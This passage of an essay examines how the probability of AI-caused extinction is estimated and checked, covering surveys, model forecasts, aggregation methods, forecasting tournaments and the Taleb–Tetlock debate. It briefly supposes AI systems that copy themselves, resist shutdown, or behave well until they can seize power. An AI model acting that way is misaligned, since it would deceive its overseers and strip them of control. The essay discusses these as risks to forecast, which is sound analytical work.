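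Most respondents probably had no number in mind until somebody asked, and then based their answer on cues in the question. So neither the 5%, which a campaigner might cite, nor the 1 in 15 million, which a sceptic might cite, shows what the public really thinks about the risk of extinction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figure for AI comes from a 2023 survey in which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors received replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one version of the question, 1,321 of these researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

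Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls the resulting headlines, all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim misrepresents the survey. The question also covered outcomes that people would survive, and it had no deadline, so the 5% is not comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction by 2100. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Wording mattered here too, with between 38% and 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues asked.

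Researchers sound much less worried about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an international survey that asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential risk was not what worried them most. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, and an open question about worries gives them no reason to mention extinction.

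*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on the newest survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That majority can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because a researcher might favour slowing down because of a 1% chance of extinction, or because of unemployment, and another who puts extinction at 20% might oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful country would take the lead. The 5% from 2023 therefore remains the usual reference point, although it predates most of the AI systems now in use.

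### Who replies

Most people invited to such surveys never answer. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, 17% responded. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 20% of people with trackable invitations completed the survey.

A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Suppose that researchers who would give a terrible outcome at least a 10% chance are twice as likely to reply as their colleagues. The 38% to 51% in the 2023 survey would then correspond to only about 23% to 34% of everyone invited. The bias could also run the other way if worried researchers are tired of surveys, and we can't tell which is true from the replies alone.

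The study of 272 experts also shows how an answer scale can keep people from reporting very small probabilities. Participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Anyone who used only whole points had to give a catastrophe either zero or at least 1%. "Catastrophic" included financial losses of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction, so readers cannot treat these answers as estimates of p(doom).

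Self-selection is easiest to see in a study of an audience at Harvard. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the talk. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Afterwards it was in the 60% to 80% band.

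The people who came to hear a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone were not typical, even of Harvard. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that used the same statement, only about 40% agreed. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but probably not by that much.

Kestin and Soares also asked a different question. They adapted the wording from 2023 but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out some of the ways a catastrophe might be avoided. They also had people choose from seven bands instead of filling in a blank. When calculating averages, they counted the lowest band, "Under 5%", as 2.5%, even if an attendee who chose it believed the risk was 1 in 15 million.

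The authors acknowledge most of these problems and don't present the audience as representative. They also point out that surveys of AI researchers may be biased, since people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to think its dangers manageable. Of the ten audience members who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimate after the talk and none raised it, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

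### Why 241 language models add little

Language models cost less to survey than researchers, and every model can be made to reply. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question word for word. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%.

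Developers train language models on much of the same text, including articles about the 2023 survey, and then adjust their answers in similar ways. The models' agreement on about 10% is therefore less impressive than if 241 people had studied the subject separately and all arrived at that figure. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Counting the models' answers alongside the researchers' would partly count the researchers twice.

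Models trained on the same articles would give similar answers whether the real risk was 10% or 1%, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Adding more models doesn't help much. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the average of 241 models is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, it is hardly better than a single model. Models released from March 2026 onwards agree more closely than older ones, but Kauk notes that this may be because they share more training data.

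The more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This result is harder to explain as an echo of published opinion. Greater insight could explain it, but so could closer familiarity with what worried experts have written. Kauk suggests testing models trained without published estimates to help separate these explanations.

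### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five people estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 40%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 1 in 100,000. There are three common ways to combine their answers.

The mean is 10.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.59%. The last is calculated by converting each probability into odds, taking the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converting the result back into a probability. The same five opinions give averages that differ by as much as a factor of 17.

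| Change to one answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.2% | 1% | 0.59% |
| Highest answer rises from 40% to 80% | 18.2% | 1% | 0.84% |
| Lowest answer falls to 1 in 10 million | 10.2% | 1% | 0.24% |
| Lowest answer falls to zero | 10.2% | 1% | 0 |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answers, and barely changes if someone answers zero instead of 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean is sensitive to very small answers, perhaps too sensitive, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. The tournament had seven zeros for AI, so anyone using the geometric mean there would have to drop them or replace them with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the result. The median avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are.

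The right choice depends on why the people disagree. If one of the five has the correct account of how the catastrophe would happen, and nobody can tell which one, the probability is the mean of their answers, as it was for the gloomy and hopeful accounts of AI. If all five are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and tend to be too high or too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, the geometric mean of their odds is more sensible.

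The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the group combines its answers before or after updating on new evidence, provided everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 10, the combined odds rise tenfold either way. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Combining first takes 10.2% to 53%, but if the five people update separately and then take the mean, they get only 30%. The gap disappears if the group afterwards gives more weight to the people who predicted the evidence better, as Marvel and Webb propose for climate experts.

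Before comparing two groups' estimates, a reader can at least check that each group's answers were combined in the same way, such as by taking the median. In 2023 the researchers' mean was 16.2% and their median was 5%. Comparing that mean with the superforecasters' median of 0.38% will exaggerate the disagreement between the two groups. Someone who compares the models' 10% only with the researchers' median could conclude that the models are more pessimistic, although the models' mean is lower than the researchers' mean.

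### Asking better questions

Examples can influence people's answers, so a survey should include some from the whole range of probabilities. Coin flips work well because they carry no associations with danger. The chance of getting ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting twenty is about 1 in a million. The public's 5% lies between the chances of four and five heads, while 1 in 15 million lies between those of 23 and 24. Few people who had seen both ends of this scale would give one of these answers when they meant the other.

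Settling the order of magnitude before asking for a number also helps. An interviewer can ask whether extinction is more or less likely than ten heads in a row, then repeat the question with more or less likely events until the person is unsure. Starting different people at different points would show whether the starting point affects their answers. Someone who can only say "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000" has given a more informative answer than someone who picks 1% because it is the smallest percentage that comes to mind.

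Schneider and colleagues recommend giving a probability in more than one format. They also advise against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because readers can mistake the larger X for the larger risk. Expressing every answer as chances in a million avoids this mistake. On that scale, 5% is 50,000 and 1 in 15 million is about 0.07.

Interviewers should then look for answers that contradict each other. Extinction cannot be more likely by 2030 than by 2050, nor more likely than the death of at least 10% of humanity. One XPT participant reported that some people had rated extinction more likely by an earlier date than by a later one, and that someone had estimated that fewer than 100 humans will ever live in the future. People should have a chance to correct such mistakes, because averaging contradictory answers does not make them consistent.

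Less obvious checks can reveal a hidden assumption. In a separate set of answers, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if AI with human-level general abilities or a similarly transformative effect arrives by 2070. Anyone who held both views would have to give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, since 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. (The medians of a group don't have to fit together.) Someone who finds 22.5% too low would have to raise the 0.225% estimate or explain why 1% is too high.

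### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Each expert answers test questions in their field to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

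With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the true value about twice. An expert who misses eight times is almost certainly overconfident, since someone whose ranges were 90% reliable would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests. Cooke's method gives such an expert little or no weight. Among experts who pass, it favours those with narrower ranges, because anybody can avoid misses by making their ranges uselessly wide. The organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions the study was set up to answer.

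In 2019, Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and three colleagues used the method with 22 specialists to estimate how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100. For a world that warms by 5°C, the combined median estimate was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. That upper figure matters a great deal to anyone planning a sea wall, but computer models of ice sheets were not reliable enough to provide it on their own.

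The method suits ice sheets because the test questions resemble the real one. Specialists who give well-calibrated ranges for ice loss that satellites have already measured have shown a skill they also need to make forecasts for 2100. One could test AI experts similarly, with questions about the abilities of new systems or the number of security incidents in a year. This would expose overconfident experts on either side, but an expert could predict next year's AI systems very well and still have no special insight into whether later ones will kill everyone.

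Very small probabilities are also hard to test. Suppose an expert gives each of 20 independent events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and none of them happens. The expert passes the test, but would also have had a 36% chance of passing if the true chance of each event were 1 in 20.

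## Checking an estimate before the event can settle it

Forecasters normally learn how accurate they are by waiting for the result. This doesn't work for human extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and until then whoever gave the lowest probability will seem the most accurate. Researchers have therefore looked for things they can check sooner, such as the same people's forecasts of ordinary events.

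### Why scoring takes centuries

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. Lower is better on both scores.

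Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For a rare event, though, the Brier score gives them little incentive to do so. Suppose someone believes a disaster has a 1% chance of happening this year but says "one in a million". Their expected Brier score worsens only from 0.0099 to 0.0100, while their expected logarithmic score worsens from 0.056 to 0.138. For this reason, *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) mentions logarithmic scoring as an option for extreme risks. However, the larger penalty won't deter forecasters if the disaster would also kill whoever scores the forecasts.

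Even with honest forecasters, scores take a very long time to separate two small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. They gave a quiet year probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, so each quiet year has a likelihood ratio of about 1.009 in favour of the second forecaster. Someone who began with no preference between them would reach odds of 20 to 1 after n quiet years, where

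(0.999/0.99)^n = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

By that time, the forecasters' total logarithmic scores would differ by about 3 and their total Brier scores by only 0.03. The 81 years without a nuclear exchange since 1945 favour an annual probability of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 2 to 1. A catastrophe that left survivors would be far more informative. It would be ten times as probable under the 1% forecast as under the 0.1% forecast, and it would take more than 250 years without another catastrophe to cancel out that evidence.

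Forecasters can be tested sooner if they estimate the risks of many dangers at once. If a forecaster gave separate estimates for 331 unrelated dangers, the results from a single year could show whether they can tell 1% risks from 0.1% risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest that people practise on simulated worlds before estimating probabilities below 1%. The contests that made superforecasters known did not test this skill, because the organisers picked questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer, but in 2022 nobody knew how quickly that happens.

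Quiet years can also mislead because forecasts affect what people do. If an alarming forecast persuades governments to take precautions, a century without disaster may follow and make the forecast look mistaken. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the obstacles to checking forecasts about advanced AI, along with a shortage of forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

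### Accuracy on questions with early deadlines

Some forecasts of that kind do now have outcomes. The XPT, the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction, also asked about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

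| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake on clean technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

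In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. They were therefore less accurate than the experts about AI but more accurate about climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would give extinction a probability of zero, and it would score well for as long as extinction did not occur.

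The olympiad result alone gives a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65, which is too high because one unexpectedly fast run of progress would explain all four results. Either figure is a good reason to trust the experts more on how quickly AI improves, but it is much weaker evidence about whether very capable AI would kill everyone.

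The organisers also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views about long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The results therefore don't show that the better short-range forecasters in the tournament were either more or less worried. But the test was weak, because with only 38 questions, luck strongly affects who ranks highest and could hide a modest correlation. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AI with human-level general abilities exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

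Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while most leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year (one of seven famous problems in mathematics). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, counts this forecast among their failures.

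A good record on AI progress may not carry over to other subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) considers *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay of detailed predictions whose technical claims mostly held up but whose political and cultural claims mostly did not. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on both kinds of claim, because governments and companies will influence what happens.

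### Test questions that both sides accept

Opponents can agree beforehand on what would change their minds, instead of waiting to see who has the better record. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an attempt at this, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven AI experts who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

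The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not the reason they had changed their numbers. The groups remained far apart even though, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

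One of the best questions the researchers found was whether the AI evaluator METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. The concerned group would be less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

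That figure depends on measuring the gap in percentage points, as an invented example shows. Suppose a worrier at 20% thinks the finding is 80% likely, and would move to 22% if it came and 12% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. (For each of them, the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, equals the present estimate, as Bayes' rule requires.)

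| | Worrier | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | Worrier's estimate divided by sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Dangerous abilities found | 22% | 0.4% | 21.6 | 55 |
| None found | 12% | 0.05% | 12.0 | 240 |

The finding would more than triple the sceptic's estimate, yet the gap in percentage points would grow. If nothing turned up, that gap would shrink, but the ratio between the two people's estimates would grow. A sceptic at 0.12% has to raise their estimate more than ninefold to narrow the gap by one percentage point, so the 5% may understate how much a sceptic could learn by 2030.

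The project also showed why AI progress alone would not settle much of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%.

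Much of the remaining disagreement came from the two groups' starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group compared AI to the arrival of humans among other large mammals. These are two of the reference classes that lead to different priors for extinction. Both groups also said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers changed theirs, which suggests some of them were relying partly on other people's judgment.

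A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. This point would be stronger if those records included success at forecasting AI, but superforecasters did worse than the experts on the four AI results in the XPT. Still, the commenter is right that the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a break with history, and the concerned group did not convince the sceptics.

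### Conditional trees

Good test questions are hard to think of, so the institute also tried a more systematic way of producing them. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then for events that were at least 10% likely and would considerably change their estimate. Some events depended on earlier ones, so the answers could form a branching tree. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would update their extinction estimate if it did or didn't happen.

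The team ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much someone should expect an answer to change their estimate. A question about a dramatic event can score low if the event almost certainly won't happen. For example, suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 1%. One event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would raise their estimate to 50%. Another has a 30% chance and would raise it only to 2%. Learning whether the first event happens would move their estimate by about 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 for the second, so the second question is about six times as useful.

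Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One interview question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Its answer would give the superforecasters 3.55% as much information as learning whether AI causes extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites.

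These numbers are eight people's quick guesses about unlikely events, and nobody yet knows whether they would update as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check once the answers are known. They also found hints that superforecasters and experts want different evidence. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in making AI safe. If that is right, the answer to a question may change one group's estimates without changing the other's.

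### Smaller disasters

Forecasts of concrete harm are also easier to score. A forecast that AI will kill a thousand people within a year can be checked when the year ends, but nobody can soon check a forecast that it will kill a billion. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, covers both smaller and larger losses. Harford discussed AIRO when he criticised p(doom), and he thought its smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks".

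The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models as forecasters. Each week, every model does its own research on the web and submits probabilities with short reasons. At launch there were four models, and the dashboard reported the median of their answers. An AI incident can reach a given severity level through deaths, illness or economic damage, with 100,000 deaths counting the same as $220 billion in damage.

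The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe in which a tenth of humanity or more dies. They thought it had a 0.47% chance of happening by the end of 2030, rising to 6% by the end of 2050. These estimates were higher than those of the institute's panel of human experts. Harford reported a figure below 5% by 2050, which may come from a later update. The institute notes that one AI model matched superforecasters on its general forecasting test in July 2026. That result gives some reason to trust the models' forecasts of smaller harms, but it can't show that a model's 6% is right, and the four models may share the same mistakes.

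AIRO also asks how the risks would change if AI improved faster than expected. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on questions of this form ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary questions when the institute tested it about a year before his article. Researchers there are now studying the problem with a strategy game, because they can replay the same game many times, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

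Small harms are evidence about large ones only if they have similar causes. A thousand deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice would be a terrible failure but little evidence that AI is trying to seize power, whereas the same number caused by agents resisting shutdown would be much more relevant. AIRO helps by forecasting misalignment, cyber and biological incidents separately.

The relation between small and large disasters also has to stay the same as they get bigger. Suppose the share of incidents that kill more than K people falls in proportion to K^(−α). The number α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Among incidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the share that kill at least 800 million would be:

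| Tail index α | Share reaching 800 million deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 700 million |

Twenty such incidents would still leave an estimate of α uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. If the best estimate were 1, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 300 million. That range assumes the same formula holds up to the largest death tolls, which nobody could confirm from incidents that killed thousands.

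Small disasters can also change the risk of large ones. After an incident that kills a thousand people, governments might tighten their rules and make a catastrophe less likely. But an AI system that wanted to seize power would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so there might be no small disasters at all, and in that case their absence would not be reassuring.

Finally, somebody has to record the small harms properly. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that its data come from voluntary reports, so they are a biased sample. Forecasting projects also convert deaths into money at different rates. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* quotes a question on the betting site Manifold that counts each death as $10 million of damage, whereas AIRO's figures imply $2.2 million. The same accident could count as a billion-dollar disaster in one project and fall well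 below that threshold in the other.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used to reward forecasts about 2100, does not require a disaster to occur. In the version that Karger and colleagues describe, the organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score both teams within days, even if the question concerns the next 25 years.

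The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could succeed without working out the true answer, by colluding or all making the same lazy guess, so the organisers need rules that make this impractical.

Even without collusion, the method can reward conformity. Suppose someone has noticed a danger that everyone else has missed, and puts the risk at 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. They can expect to score best by writing 1%. If both teams have read the same well-known report and settle on its 5%, they will score very well whether or not the report is right. Karger and colleagues would therefore also ask people for their own forecast of the event, which would record the dissenter's 20% but not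 reward it.

The XPT gives some reason to worry about this. The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of long-run risk, but those who did best on the 38 resolved questions did not. One explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the median can predict it easily. That would also explain why the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

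Karger and colleagues call measures of this kind a silver standard and would trust them only where they have proved useful, for instance by predicting real outcomes.

### Numbers that have to fit together

Anyone can also check immediately whether a person's estimates contradict each other. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish coherence, meaning that judgments obey the rules of probability, from correspondence, meaning that they match the facts. When neither can be tested, they suggest checking whether people give similar answers to similar questions. The public's estimates of extinction risk would fail this check badly, because they depended heavily on the format of the question.

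AIRO's figures for an AI-caused catastrophe pass the simplest coherence test, since the risk never falls as the period lengthens. One can go further and work out the yearly risk they imply:

| Period | Chance by the end of it | Implied average yearly chance during it |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| From then to 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

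The forecasts don't contradict each other, but they imply that the risk jumps about fourteenfold after the first year and falls by half after 2050. There might be good reasons for both changes. AI systems are becoming more capable, and if humanity gets through the first decades, it may have learned to control them. A critic can ask whether the forecasters had these reasons in mind or picked a number for each date that seemed about right.

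The same test applies to yearly figures that people treat as harmless. Someone who puts the risk at 1% a year and expects it to stay there has to accept a 52% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If they also put the risk by 2100 at about 10%, they need to explain why the yearly risk will fall, or lower their yearly estimate to about 0.14%.

The probabilities of different kinds of catastrophe must also be consistent with the probability of any catastrophe. AIRO gives any global catastrophe an 8.5% chance by 2050 and an AI-caused one 6%. That leaves 2.5% for futures with a catastrophe but no AI-caused one, including those with nuclear wars and natural pandemics. Suppose a reader accepts both numbers but also gives a 4% chance to a nuclear war before 2050 that kills a tenth of humanity, with no AI-caused catastrophe in that period. These three estimates are inconsistent, so at least one has to change,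 but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

Coherence tests also can't show whose estimates are better when each person's estimates are consistent. Someone who gives every catastrophe at every date a probability of zero passes every such test, and someone who expects extinction within five years could too.

### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks most of this checking measures the wrong thing. He and Philip Tetlock, who created the superforecasting research, have argued for years about whether skill at answering yes-or-no questions is any evidence of skill at estimating extreme losses.

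*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The prediction and the bet can both be right. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, a rise is more likely, but the market's average change is a 2.3% fall. A record of correct yes-or-no predictions would not show whether the trader understood this.

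For disasters, the difference can be enormous. If P(x) is the chance that a loss is greater than x, then the expected loss from disasters larger than some threshold K is

K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over all x above K

where the sum is an integral. The first term is the threshold multiplied by the chance of passing it, which is all that a yes-or-no forecast supplies. When tails are thin, the second term is small for high thresholds. With the power law used above, the two terms together are α/(α − 1) times the first, provided α is greater than 1. If α is 3, that is 1.5 times. If α is 1.15, it is nearly 8 times, and if α is 1 or less, the expected loss has no finite value. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put α well below 1 for wars and pandemics.

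Tetlock and colleagues reply that they did not design their research to measure such tails. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and the superforecasters supplied them. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb needs probabilities himself. He accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous and would reserve precaution for systemic, fat-tailed dangers, but somebody still has to decide when such a danger is too improbable to take seriously. Otherwise anyone could block a new technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, by inventing a frightening scenario.

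That is a good reply to anyone who says probabilities are irrelevant to extreme risks, but it doesn't show that superforecasters estimate those probabilities well. A hypothetical example in the same paper, loosely based on past tournaments, suggests otherwise. A government that wants warning of half of the events that will happen would get false alarms for 16% of the events that won't happen if it relied on superforecasters, and for 31% if it relied on ordinary forecasters. If it wants warning of 99% of the events that will happen, the figures rise to 90% and 96%. Skill roughly halves the false alarms for a government that can tolerate missing half the events, but it hardly helps one that must not miss any, as with extinction.

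Taleb and colleagues deny that the two approaches complement each other. They ask how it helps to know that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea is 17% and not 15%. Tetlock and colleagues had already given a better example, asking what an American president would have done in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A tenfold increase could easily justify buying masks and vaccines, even if no one knew how many people the pandemic might kill.

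Taleb's argument is weaker for the largest disasters, because the number of people alive limits how many can die. Suppose two forecasters agree on the chance that AI kills at least a certain number of people, but one thinks that the tail index is 0.5 and the other that it is 2. With a limit of eight billion deaths, this is how many they should expect if the threshold is passed:

| Threshold | Expected deaths if α = 2 | Expected deaths if α = 0.5 |
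|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 2,000 | 5.7 million |
| 800 million deaths | 1.5 billion | 4.3 billion |

At the lower threshold, their expected losses differ by a factor of about 2,800, although their yes-or-no forecasts would receive the same score. At the higher threshold, they differ by less than a factor of three, which is small compared with the disagreement about the probability itself. For extinction, they could disagree about the size of the loss only by valuing future generations differently. Taleb's objection therefore counts most against using AIRO's forecasts of small harms to estimate total losses, and least against asking for the probability of extinction. It doesn't settle whether anyone can estimate that probability well.

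### What each check can refute

| Check | What it can refute | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the event | A high yearly risk, after decades without the event | Whether the risk is 1% or 0.1% a year |
| Short-range accuracy | A claim to be good at forecasting, or a mistaken view of how fast AI is improving | Whether very capable AI would cause a catastrophe |
| Agreed test questions | An account that made the observed answer very unlikely | Most of the gap between 20% and 0.12%, at least by 2030 |
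| Smaller disasters | A forecast that moderate harms will be common, or that they will be rare | The chance of a far larger disaster, especially one with a different cause |
| Reciprocal scoring | A person's beliefs about what other forecasters think | Whether the other forecasters are right |
| Coherence tests | A set of estimates that contradict each other | Which estimate is wrong, or whether a consistent set is true |

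## Deciding whether a probability is small enough to ignore

Someone can accept an estimate of a catastrophe's probability and still say it is too small to act on. Under the rule of minimizing expected loss, no probability above zero is too small in itself, because a large enough loss can make up for it. Many people who are happy to use this rule for ordinary decisions are reluctant to accept its conclusions when probabilities become tiny.

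### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would come back the next day with ten times the money, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses because he doubts that the man has that much.

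The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and would use them to keep any promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Multiplying those days by the probability gives an expected gain of 100 happy days. Pascal values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000 and always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

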